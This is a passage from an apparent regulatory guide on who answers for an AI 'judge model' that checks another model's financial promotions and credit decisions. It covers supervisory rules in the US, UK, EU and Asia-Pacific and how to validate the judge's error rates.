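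1. The firm had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable.
2. The supervisor reasonably carried out the duties that the procedures gave them, and had no reasonable cause to believe that people were not complying with those procedures.

For the bond promotion that left out the risk of loss, whether the first condition was met would depend on how the chain was designed. If the validator had reported that the selection software often dropped relevant rules from the checklist, as the Capital One prototype did about once per draft, the supervisor would struggle to argue that the system could be expected to catch the omission. The second condition would depend on how the supervisor handled the error figures and complaints.

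This law assumes a human offender. If the marketing employee wrote a proper prompt and the drafting model dropped the warning, perhaps no person under the supervisor broke the law. The SEC could still pursue the firm over a misleading promotion, but its case against the supervisor would be weaker.

FINRA can bring a case under Rule 3110 without establishing an underlying violation, according to its *Regulatory Notice 22-10*. It can charge a supervisor over a badly designed system before any customer loses money. The UK duty of responsibility, by contrast, arises only after the firm has broken a requirement.

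FINRA's rules also place the initial duty to supervise on the firm's president or chief executive. Quoting an SEC decision, FINRA states that the president keeps ultimate responsibility for a function until he or she reasonably delegates it to "another person in that firm". The president remains responsible if he or she knows, or ought to know, that the delegate is doing the job badly. A supplier's language model is neither a person nor part of the firm, so if the American brokerage switched on the judge model without putting anyone in charge of it, the president would remain responsible.

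Supervisors must also investigate "red flags" (signs of possible misconduct) and act reasonably on what they find. A sudden rise in the judge model's pass rate after a supplier's update could well be a red flag. The firm can use this signal only if it assigns someone to watch the pass rate.

### When a chief compliance officer is charged

A chief compliance officer in the United States is by default an adviser. When supervision fails, FINRA looks first to business managers. It charges the compliance officer under Rule 3110 only if the firm gave that person supervisory responsibility and the person did not carry it out reasonably. Such charges are rare. Of nearly 440 FINRA cases over supervisory failures from 2018 to 2021, 28 included a charge against a chief compliance officer. In only ten of those, about 2% of the total, the officer was not also the chief executive or president. The figures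 leave out cases against anti-money-laundering officers and those over other kinds of misconduct, so they understate the risks of the job as a whole.

A firm can give its chief compliance officer supervisory responsibility without quite meaning to, because FINRA treats an implied designation as enough. The firm's written procedures may assign the officer to maintain or enforce supervisory procedures, or a senior manager may ask the officer to help with a particular review.

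Judge models make it more likely that a compliance officer will become a supervisor by accident. A compliance department is advising when it writes guidelines and answers questions, but it is enforcing the firm's procedures when it runs a model whose verdict decides whether each promotion goes out. FINRA describes enforcement as one of the duties usually reserved for line supervisors. A compliance chief who takes over the model because nobody else wants it could, by that decision alone, become a supervisor with personal liability.

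After finding a failure, FINRA still decides whether a formal charge is appropriate. It is more likely to charge an officer who ignored several red flags, never wrote procedures for a line of business, or failed in a way that led to a violation and probable harm to customers. It is less likely to charge one who had too little staff or budget, had too many other duties, or needed time to adapt to a new business. Reporting these problems to the firm's leaders counts in the officer's favour.

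Poorly defined or confusingly shared responsibilities also weigh against charging an officer. This is nearly the opposite of the UK position, where a gap between two managers' statements can count against both. The American approach is fairer to an officer who inherits unclear responsibilities, but it gives that officer less reason to clarify them. FINRA can charge the firm, its president or a business manager instead, so someone senior still has an incentive to fix the problem.

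### What the chief executive certifies

FINRA's *3120. Supervisory Control System* also requires a firm to identify to FINRA one or more principals who test its supervisory procedures and amend them where the tests reveal a need. At least once a year, these principals must give senior management a report summarizing the test results and any significant exceptions. If the firm had gross revenue of $200 million or more in the previous year, the report must also include, where relevant, figures on customer complaints and a discussion of compliance work in areas such as sales practices.

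The validator's results for the judge model would belong in this report. After reading that the firm should expect 270 rule-breaking promotions a month, a president could no longer claim to have no reason to know that the control was performing badly.

The chief executive then signs an annual certificate, whose wording is set out in FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*. It contains four statements:

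1. The firm has processes to establish, maintain, review and modify policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and to test periodically whether they work.
2. The chief executive has met the chief compliance officer at least once in the past 12 months to discuss those processes.
3. A report documents the processes, the chief executive and chief compliance officer have reviewed it, and it has gone or will shortly go to the board and audit committee.
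4. The chief executive has consulted the chief compliance officer and others as needed to make these statements.

According to FINRA, the person who signs the certificate certifies only that the processes are in place, and signing does not in itself make that person responsible for a line of business. The supporting report does not have to contain any conclusions. A chief executive could sign truthfully while the judge model was passing hundreds of misleading promotions, as long as the firm had a process for testing the model.

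The certificate gives the compliance chief some leverage. If the compliance chief concludes that the certificate has no adequate basis and the chief executive signs it anyway, the chief executive breaks FINRA's general rule on commercial honour. A compliance chief who has never seen test results for the judge model could refuse to support the certificate until someone produces them. As of October 2026, FINRA was preparing to ask the SEC to approve a change to the annual deadline.

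### What a New York bank certifies about its monitoring software

The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which regulates banks and money transmitters licensed in the state, asks for a certificate about the checking programme itself under Part 504, a rule that has applied since January 2017. The department's investigations had found weak monitoring at several institutions, and in NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* it blamed poor governance and accountability at senior levels.

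Part 504 covers two kinds of control, which may be manual or automated. Transaction monitoring searches completed payments for signs of money laundering, and filtering stops payments that US sanctions prohibit. By 15 April each year, the institution must file either a board resolution or a "compliance finding" by one or more senior officers. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) notes that every director must sign the resolution. The signatories assert three things:

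1. They have reviewed whatever documents, reports, certifications and opinions they needed from staff, suppliers and others.
2. They have taken all steps necessary to confirm that the programme complies with section 504.3 of the rule.
3. To the best of their knowledge, the programme complied for the year in question.

The substantive requirements are in section 504.3, whose text Justia publishes. The institution must set detection thresholds designed to catch suspicious activity, and document both the thresholds and the assumptions behind them. It must test the whole programme before and after launch, including the data, logic, model validation and output, and keep checking that the thresholds still make sense. It also needs controls over changes, a process for selecting suppliers, adequate funding, qualified people, and written protocols for who decides what to do about an alert.

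These requirements make the signature more meaningful than FINRA's certificate, because the signature covers the condition of a particular programme. But section 504.3 sets no maximum error rate, and a director who signs does not assert that the software caught every suspicious payment.

A similar certificate for the invented firm's judge model would improve considerably on what the UK requires. Someone would have to sign that the firm had set its thresholds to suit the risk of misleading promotions, had tested the selection of rules as well as the verdicts, and controlled changes. Nobody could honestly sign that the firm controlled changes if the supplier could update the underlying model without the firm's approval.

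NYDFS originally proposed a stricter rule, which would have required the chief compliance officer or an equivalent to certify, with possible criminal penalties for an incorrect or false certificate. It would also have prohibited institutions from altering the programme to avoid filing suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the staff to review all its alerts. The final rule lets the board or senior officers sign and drops the criminal clause. It replaces the prohibition with a requirement to document weaknesses that need material improvement and the planned and ongoing repairs. WilmerHale explains that the prohibition would have prevented institutions from adjusting their systems in response to large numbers of false positives.

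That objection is fair, since a system shouldn't overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. But the invented firm would also face the temptation that the prohibition addressed. If the compliance officer can't keep up with doubtful drafts, the easiest remedy is to lower the upper threshold until the queue shrinks, which lets more bad promotions go out. Documenting the reason for each threshold change would at least make this visible.

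Corporate Compliance Insights notes that signing the certificate can still put directors and senior officers at personal risk, although the rule contains no criminal penalties, and the department relied partly on an improper certificate in its 2022 case against Robinhood Crypto. The section reproduced in Justia's *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding* requires institutions to keep the supporting records for five years.

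In its answers to common questions, which appear in Mondaq's *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation*, the department also said that it expects full compliance and that an institution may not certify until it complies. A bank with a known fault can document the fault and the planned repair, but if the fault is serious enough to amount to non-compliance, nobody can sign, and the bank misses its filing.

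### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) introduced its Managers-In-Charge regime in 2017 without new legislation. Each licensed firm names at least one person for each of eight core functions: overall management, key business lines, operational control and review, risk management, finance and accounting, information technology, compliance, and anti-money-laundering. One person may be in charge of several functions. The SFC expects those in charge of overall management and key business lines to be "responsible officers", whom it approves individually. Those in charge of the other functions don't need its approval.

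The penalties come from an older law, the Securities and Futures Ordinance. If a firm's misconduct is attributable to neglect by someone involved in managing the firm, that person is guilty of misconduct too. The SFC can reprimand the manager, ban them from the industry, or fine them up to HK$10 million or three times the profit made or loss avoided, whichever is higher.

The SFC's circular of 12 November 2024 on generative AI language models took effect immediately. It makes senior management responsible for oversight throughout a model's life. The SFC expects them to involve competent people from the business, risk, compliance and technology functions. It classes investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses, for which a person must check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client.

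A message urging customers with a lot of cash to buy a particular bond fund is arguably a recommendation. If so, the invented firm's Hong Kong arm could not send it on the judge model's verdict alone, and the named managers would answer for the quality of both the human review and the model.

Singapore takes a softer approach through the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, which took effect in September 2021. Firms should identify the senior managers responsible for core functions, make sure they are fit for the job, and hold them responsible for the staff and business under them. Firms with fewer than 50 staff have more latitude. Breaking the guidelines is not an offence, but MAS takes them into account when it assesses a firm. Managers are at risk mainly under other laws, which let MAS ban people who are not fit and proper from working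 in finance.

On 13 November 2025, MAS began consulting on separate guidelines for AI risk management. The guidelines would make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk, and would require firms to keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls from development to retirement. The drafts cover generative AI and AI agents, so a judge model would presumably need its own entry in the inventory, separate from the drafting model. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and MAS proposed a 12-month transition period, so firms would not have to comply fully before 2027.

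### Australia and Ireland

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and superannuation trustees (who run pension funds) since March 2025. It does not cover ordinary fund managers, so it would apply to the invented firm only if the firm ran a superannuation fund. Two regulators administer the regime jointly, one for financial soundness and one for conduct. Firms register their accountable persons, including the executives responsible for compliance and for information systems.

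Accountable persons must take reasonable steps to prevent a material breach of specified financial laws. Under the statute, these steps include good governance and risk controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. An executive who let the judge model's owner change thresholds without anyone's approval would struggle to show that they had adequate safeguards against inappropriate delegation.

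The Australian regime differs from the others in its penalties. The regulators can disqualify an accountable person who breaches these duties, and the firm must cut their variable pay. To make that cut possible, firms generally have to hold back at least 40% of the person's variable pay for four years, which suits errors that take time to surface, as misleading promotions often do. The person does not face a fine for the breach itself, but can be fined for being knowingly involved in the firm's own contravention.

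Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime is the closest to the UK's. It has applied since July 2024 to banks, most insurers and some investment firms, including those that hold client assets. It has applied to their independent non-executive directors since July 2025. It covers people in jobs that require approval from the Central Bank of Ireland. As in the UK, firms prepare statements of responsibilities and a map of who is responsible for what. Each person must take steps that are reasonable in the circumstances to prevent the firm from committing a breach in the area they are responsible for.

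The Central Bank must prove that the person did not take those steps. It can seek a fine of up to €1 million or disqualification, and the High Court must confirm the sanction. The 2023 law behind the regime also lets the Central Bank act against individuals for breaching their own conduct standards without first proving a breach by the firm.

### How the regimes compare

None of the rules or guidance above deals specifically with one AI model checking another, so the last column of the table gives the nearest text.

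| Regime | Who is named | Standard | Who proves it | What the individual can lose | Nearest text on a model that checks a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers (FINRA and SEC) | Designated supervisors; the president by default; the chief executive as certifier | Reasonable supervision | The regulator; a supervisor using the statutory defence needs evidence for it | Money (fines), and the right to work in the industry through suspension or a bar | FINRA's 2024 notice covers AI used in supervision, whoever or whatever wrote the text |
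| New York, Part 504 | Every director, or one or more senior officers | All steps necessary to confirm compliance, and a true statement to the best of their knowledge | NYDFS | Depends on other laws; the rule has no individual penalty of its own | Requires testing and model validation, but for software that checks transactions |
| Hong Kong | A manager for each of eight core functions | No misconduct by the firm through the manager's consent or neglect | The SFC | Fine, reprimand, or a ban | The 2024 circular requires human review of high-risk output |
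| Singapore | Senior managers of core functions | Fitness for the role, and responsibility for the area | No separate liability under the guidelines; MAS under other laws | A ban under other laws | Draft AI risk guidelines of November 2025, covering AI in general |
| Australia | Registered accountable persons | Reasonable steps | The regulators, subject to review by a tribunal | Variable pay and the right to hold such a role | None in the accountability statute |
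| Ireland | Holders of pre-approved jobs | Steps reasonable in the circumstances | The Central Bank; the High Court confirms sanctions | Up to €1 million, and disqualification | None in the accountability statute |

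## Deciding which verdicts a model may give without a person

The senior manager who answers for a judge model must decide which of its verdicts can take effect without a person's involvement, and can't decide this on accuracy alone. Some rules require a particular qualified person to perform an act, and a firm breaks them by leaving the act to a model, however good the model is. Other rules protect individuals from significant decisions made without real human involvement. Most compliance rules require only that the firm's system work well enough, and these are the only ones that allow a judge model's verdict to be final.

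### Acts that a qualified person must perform

FINRA's Rule 2210 requires a registered principal to approve most retail communications in advance. At the invented firm's American brokerage, principals would spend 1,500 hours a month on these approvals, at ten minutes for each of the 9,000 promotions that the judge model would otherwise release. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) describes two exceptions: posts on interactive online forums, and communications that neither make a financial recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. The judge model could therefore release a notice of holiday opening hours without a principal's approval, but not an email announcing the bond fund.

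In the same notice, published on 9 July, FINRA proposed to replace the general requirement with procedures that each firm would write for deciding which retail communications need a principal's approval before use. Firms would consider factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message makes a recommendation or includes performance figures, and whether it seems tailored to a particular audience. A firm that released some messages unreviewed would have to train its staff, monitor what went out and follow up problems. FINRA gave the speed and volume of AI-generated text as one reason for the change. It also accepted that generative AI can be part of a reasonable supervisory system if firms vet, test and monitor it. FINRA took comments until 11 September, and the current requirement applies until a new rule takes effect.

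FINRA's figures suggest that a principal's approval catches fewer problems than one might hope. From 2023 to 2025, its staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use and found 10% noncompliant, even though a principal must approve each communication before the firm files it. Firms have to file only certain kinds of communication, so the rate for all retail communications could be quite different.

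A separate FINRA proposal (2026) would let firms publish performance projections, which Rule 2210 now mostly prohibits, if they have a sound basis for them. It would change the judge model's checklist but not who must approve the message.

UK law requires a personal judgement on suspicious activity reports, which firms send to the National Crime Agency when they suspect money laundering. Staff report their suspicions to the firm's nominated officer. Under 2017 regulations, which ICAEW's *The nominated officer* summarises for accountants, the officer must consider each internal report using the relevant information the firm holds, and decide whether it gives grounds for knowing or suspecting money laundering or terrorist financing. HMRC's *Appoint a nominated officer and train staff for money laundering supervision*, the UK tax authority's guidance for businesses it supervises, recommends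 appointing someone who can decide independently whether to report. An officer at a regulated firm who has reasonable grounds for suspicion and fails to report promptly can face up to five years in prison.

A judge model can collect the transactions, summarise the customer's history and draft the report, but it can't make the determination, because suspicion in English law is a state of mind. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* (2006) that to suspect something is to think it a more than fanciful possibility. A model's score of 0.8 is evidence from which an officer may form a suspicion. An officer who adopts every score without looking at the case has arguably not made a determination either.

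But the officer's duty to consider a case starts only when someone reports it. Monitoring software raises many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and analysts traditionally close those before they reach the officer. If a judge model closes them instead, the model decides which cases the officer gets to consider, which is a large transfer of judgement. The 2017 regulations don't plainly forbid this, but the firm would have to defend it as part of an adequate monitoring system. The model's mistakes would also be hard to notice, since a money launderer whose alert it wrongly closes won't complain.

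### Acts that the law leaves to the firm

UK law on promotions gives the invented firm much more freedom than Rule 2210 does. Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits anyone acting in the course of business from communicating an invitation to invest, unless they are an authorised firm or an authorised firm has approved the content. The invented firm doesn't need an exemption because it is authorised and issues its own promotions. Under the FCA's general rules, it must make sure its promotions are fair, clear and not misleading, and have adequate systems and controls. Neither section 21 nor those general rules require a person with a particular qualification to read a routine promotion.

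The same judge model could therefore release the same 9,000 emails lawfully in London and unlawfully in New York. The UK rules are stricter for a firm that approves promotions for unauthorised companies, because it has generally needed specific FCA permission to do so since February 2024.

The UK firm is free only to choose how it checks its promotions. If 270 of the month's promotions mislead customers, the firm has broken the rule 270 times, and the quality of its checking system matters mainly in setting the penalty and in judging whether its managers took reasonable steps.

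### Decisions about individual customers

Suppose the firm also lends money to customers against their investments. One model proposes to refuse a loan, and a judge model certifies that the refusal follows the lending policy. Data protection law now applies, because the verdict affects a particular person.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026. The new rules apply to "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, that are taken without meaningful human involvement. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A check by a second model, however careful, doesn't count as human involvement.

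Approvals as well as refusals may count as significant decisions. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), cover only adverse effects, but the general rules have no such limit, so granting somebody a large loan could qualify.

For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a trained person to review each decision before it takes effect, consider the data behind it and have the authority to change it. Spot checks aren't sufficient because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because the designer's work comes long before any decision about a real customer. The validator who tested a judge model, the manager who set its thresholds and the officer who reads a monthly sample all help to show that the firm controls the model, but none of them makes a particular refusal a human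 decision.

The firm may still automate the refusal. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the reform as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) lists four safeguards. The firm must give the customer information about the decision, let them make representations, provide a human review if they want one, and let them contest the result. It normally has a month to respond. Tighter restrictions apply where the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records.

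UK lenders can therefore involve a person in every decision or offer customers a human review afterwards. A lender runs a risk if its loan officer clicks through certified refusals while the firm offers customers no safeguards because it believes a human decided. If the officer's involvement turns out to be token, the firm has broken the law on every refusal. A lender that isn't sure whether the involvement is enough can offer the safeguards anyway.

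The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Arnold & Porter expects the code that follows to carry more weight, because courts will have to take it into account. Firms need the clarity because they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, according to evidence cited in the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026).

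### When a score is already the decision

In the EU, a human signature at the end of the process may not be enough. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled on a dispute that began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

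Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).
3. It has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the third condition, the German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, the Court held that producing it was itself an automated decision.

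The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the lender alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score, and the lender couldn't explain it because lenders generally didn't know how SCHUFA calculated scores. Boardman, a data protection lawyer, notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that both the agency and the lender must therefore comply with Article 22.

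This reasoning applies to some judge models. A loan officer who follows the judge model's verdict in nearly every case is in much the same position as the German banks, so the verdict could be the decision even though the officer signs the letter. The ruling applies directly to lending in the EU. UK courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it.

Article 22 is much harder to apply to promotions. When a model finds that an email about a bond fund is misleading, it assesses a text and makes no decision about a customer, so Article 22 doesn't apply even if the compliance officer always agrees with the model. The same is true when a model checks that a refusal letter contains the required wording.

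The gap in protection is also smaller when one lender runs both models, since it holds all the information and can explain the result. An outside supplier that sells verdicts to many lenders looks more like SCHUFA, but it may not be a "controller" in data protection law if it only follows each lender's instructions. SCHUFA was a controller because it decided for itself how to use people's data.

When two models work in a chain, it can also be unclear which one decides. If the judge model certifies 99% of the refusals the drafting model proposes, the drafting model may already have settled most cases. The lender can investigate by counting how often each later stage changes the result.

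Such counts have limits. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score, and the Court set no percentage for "strongly". Suppose the loan officer reverses 2 of 400 certified refusals in a month. The officer may be approving refusals without reading them, or may be reading carefully and finding that the model is nearly always right. To tell which, someone has to test whether the officer notices errors.

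The consequences are heavier in the EU than in the UK. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the customer never objects. A lender may automate the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, the law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. Even then, the lender must provide safeguards.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

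Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

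Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For lending, it therefore works more like a requirement for an adequate system of human oversight. The overseers must be people, so a lender couldn't comply by having a judge model monitor the lending model. The judge model could help by flagging cases for the overseers to review.

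The high-risk requirements, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A private lender's system already in use by the first date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that launched a system in November 2027 and made no significant design changes might never have to comply with Article 14.

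### Sorting the verdicts

These rules suggest a procedure that the invented firm could follow before it lets any verdict take effect automatically.

1. Identify the regulated act. This is whatever happens in law when the verdict takes effect, such as publishing a promotion or refusing a loan.
2. Find who must perform it in each country where the firm operates. If the law requires a particular person, the model can only prepare the case.
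3. Rate the harm from a wrong verdict in each direction, and whether the firm could undo it.
4. Choose an automatic pass, an automatic block or a human decision, separately for each verdict the model can give.

The last step treats verdicts separately because mistakes in them do different damage. Wrongly blocking a draft email wastes a few minutes, but a customer whose loan is wrongly blocked can lose a house. The table applies the procedure to four cases under UK law.

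| Case | Who must perform the act | Harm from a wrong verdict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail promotion | The authorised firm | A false pass misleads customers, whom the firm can compensate; a false alarm causes a delay | Automatic pass for familiar, simple messages; automatic block; a person for new or complex ones |
| Suspicious activity report | The nominated officer, once someone reports a suspicion | A false pass may let criminal money disappear for good; a false alarm costs time and may delay a payment | Automatic referral to the officer, who decides whether to report |
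| Credit refusal | The lender, with a person in the decision or safeguards afterwards | A wrongly refused customer may lose a purchase that no later review can restore | Human decision, or automatic refusal with safeguards |
| Internal check of expense claims | Anyone the firm chooses | Small sums, which the firm can recover or repay | Automatic pass and automatic block, with a way to appeal |

The firm could borrow the factors in FINRA's proposal to decide which promotions a person should read. It could also have people approve master messages. If the 9,000 automatic promotions are variants of 150 masters, reading the masters takes 25 hours a month, and the judge model then also checks that each variant keeps everything important in its master. The selection software left the risk-warning rule off the checklist for the "steady income" promotion, but the promotion might well have failed this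 comparison because its master would have contained the warning.

For suspicious activity, most of the risk lies in the alerts that never reach the officer. The firm could let the model close only the kinds of alert that the officer has studied and agreed are harmless, and have an analyst reopen a random sample of the closed alerts each month. The sample would let the firm estimate how many suspicious cases the model was closing, though it wouldn't replace the officer's judgement on any reported case.

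Whether a model should refuse credit without a person depends largely on whether wrongly refused customers would challenge the result. Reading all 400 refusals at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours a month. If the firm refuses automatically and one customer in ten asks for a half-hour review, the reviews take 20 hours. Automatic refusal works well if the customers who ask are mostly the ones the model got wrong, but many people accept a refusal without knowing that they could have challenged it successfully. A lender with few refusals should probably have a person decide them all. A person should also decide any case where the judge model finds that the proposed refusal breaks the lending policy, because a faulty refusal doesn't show that the customer can afford the loan.

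Expense claims are an easy case until the firm uses the verdicts for something else. If three rejected claims trigger an automatic disciplinary warning, the firm may be making significant decisions about its employees with nobody involved. In a similar example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness, but an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. The ICO counts that as meaningful human involvement. The firm should therefore repeat the procedure from the first step whenever it uses existing verdicts for a new purpose.

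## Testing the judge model before relying on it

A firm that lets a judge model release promotions automatically needs to know how often the model passes a draft that breaks a rule. Banks have long had a similar problem with the statistical models they use to price loans and measure risk. Their regulators publish guidance on "model risk", the harm that follows when a model is wrong or misused. That guidance is a good starting point for testing a judge model, although the main American version now excludes language models.

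### Which model-risk rules cover a language model

The main UK text is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It covers banks, building societies and some large investment firms, if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input into output, either of which can be qualitative. A system that turns a promotion into the word "complies" fits that definition, and the PRA applies its principles "regardless of technology". According to Addleshaw Goddard, UK regulators don't propose AI-specific rules because they think SS1/23 and other existing frameworks already apply.

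The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance to American banks on model risk, in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its new definition of a model covers only methods that produce "quantitative estimates", and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

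A US bank that uses a judge model still has to control it, because generative AI remains subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the agencies also said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. It suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, and that a simple agent allowed to start transactions can be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank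 Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may ask. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents for examining AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

None of these texts binds the invented investment firm, because it has no permission to calculate capital with its own models and its American brokerage isn't a bank. But the PRA invites other firms to use its principles, and the head of marketing has a good reason to accept, because standard practice at banks is an obvious comparison if the FCA later asks what a competent manager would have done to test the judge.

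### What the rules ask a firm to do

The work begins with an inventory of every model the firm uses. The PRA expects it to include each model's purpose, limitations and validation findings, the people responsible for validation, and how the models depend on one another. The invented firm needs three entries: the drafting model, the judge model and the software that selects rules for the checklist. The rule-selection software left the risk-warning rule off the checklist for the "steady income" promotion, yet the firm could easily forget to list it because it looks like background infrastructure.

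Dependencies between the models matter because the drafting model supplies everything the judge reads. When a firm adjusts a model whose output feeds another, the PRA expects it to assess the effect on the second model and, if the adjustment is material, to have both models independently validated. If marketing rewrites the drafting model's instructions to produce 40-word messages, a judge tested on 80-word messages needs another test, even though the judge itself has not changed.

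Independent validation comes next. Under SS1/23, validators should have no part in developing the model and no stake in whether the firm approves it. Firms within its scope must show that validators report separately from the people who build and own models. The American agencies now put less weight on reporting lines and say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review. The invented firm would do better to follow the PRA. Even if a reviewer inside the marketing department does honest work, an outsider will find it hard to tell.

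Both sets of guidance also call for "effective challenge", which SR 26-2 describes as critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to bring about changes. Influence is the easiest of these to neglect. A validator may correctly report that the judge misses one violation in ten, and the firm may still launch on the planned date. The PRA wants validators to have access to the board or its committees, and expects whoever approves a model to make sure the firm acts on the validators' recommendations. It also expects validators to know the business that uses the model.

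SS1/23 also sets out who is responsible for the testing system as a whole. The firm names the most senior person responsible for the risks from its models and records this in that manager's statement of responsibilities. The owners of individual models remain responsible for them. The board sets the firm's appetite for model risk, including thresholds for acceptable performance and a tolerance for errors. At the invented firm, the board would therefore have to decide how many false passes it could accept, instead of leaving that to whoever set the judge's thresholds.

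### What the test has to measure

Suppose the validator assembles a month's 10,000 drafts with known answers, and 500 of them break a rule. To keep the arithmetic simple, the judge either passes or flags each draft. It flags 90% of the 500 and wrongly flags 4% of the rest.

| | Breaks a rule | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 450 | 380 | 830 |
| Judge passes | 50 | 9,120 | 9,170 |
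| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The firm would publish 50 rule-breaking promotions a month. The earlier estimate of 270 came from the judge's own scores, which averaged 0.97 on the drafts it released. If the validator found only 50, those scores would be too low. They could just as easily have been too high, so the firm needs to test them against answers that don't come from the judge.

Overall accuracy is a bad way to report this result. The judge is right about 9,570 drafts, or 95.7%, but a program that passed everything would score 95%. The head of marketing needs the catch rate (the share of violations the judge flags) and the false-alarm rate separately. The number of false passes is

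$$\text{false passes} = N \times \pi \times (1 - c)$$

where $N$ is the number of drafts, $\pi$ is the share that break a rule and $c$ is the catch rate. The second factor depends on the drafting model. If a new prompt raises $\pi$ from 5% to 10%, false passes double to 100 while the judge performs exactly as it did in the test.

An average catch rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 400 of the 500 violations are missing items, such as a fee or a date, and the other 100 are promotions that contain every required item but mislead as a whole. A judge that catches 390 of the first kind and 60 of the second has a catch rate of 90%, but 40 of its 50 false passes are misleading promotions, which a checklist can't find and which may well do the most damage.

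A random sample of 500 drafts would contain only about 25 violations, too few to measure the judge's catch rate precisely. If the judge caught 23 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from 75% to 98%, which means between about 11 and 125 false passes a month. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about 250 violations, and if the judge caught 225, the interval would narrow to between 86% and 93%, or roughly 34 to 72 false passes. The validator can get the same precision on the catch rate from a few hundred drafts by deliberately collecting 250 that break rules, but these need to resemble real violations, and violations invented for a test tend to be more clear-cut.

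The PRA raised a similar concern in its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), slides it presented to 21 firms. Firms often test models on clean, curated data and then use them in messier conditions, so the test results are too optimistic. For the invented firm, the best test material is probably real drafts that compliance officers rejected before it adopted the models, customer complaints, and violations by the current drafting model.

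Somebody also has to decide the right answers. At Capital One, Purpura and colleagues used a larger language model to produce the answer key, so their results partly measure how closely a small model agrees with a large one. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino and colleagues, 2025), a compliance benchmark, used legal experts instead. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, the experts marked whether each system violated particular articles of the EU's AI Act, and the researchers compared other models' verdicts with the experts' labels. For promotions, experts are the better choice, even though they will disagree about what misleads a customer. The validator should have two people label each draft separately and report how often they agree. If two compliance officers agree on only 85% of the hard cases, a judge that matches one of them on 95% of those cases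 may just have learned that officer's habits.

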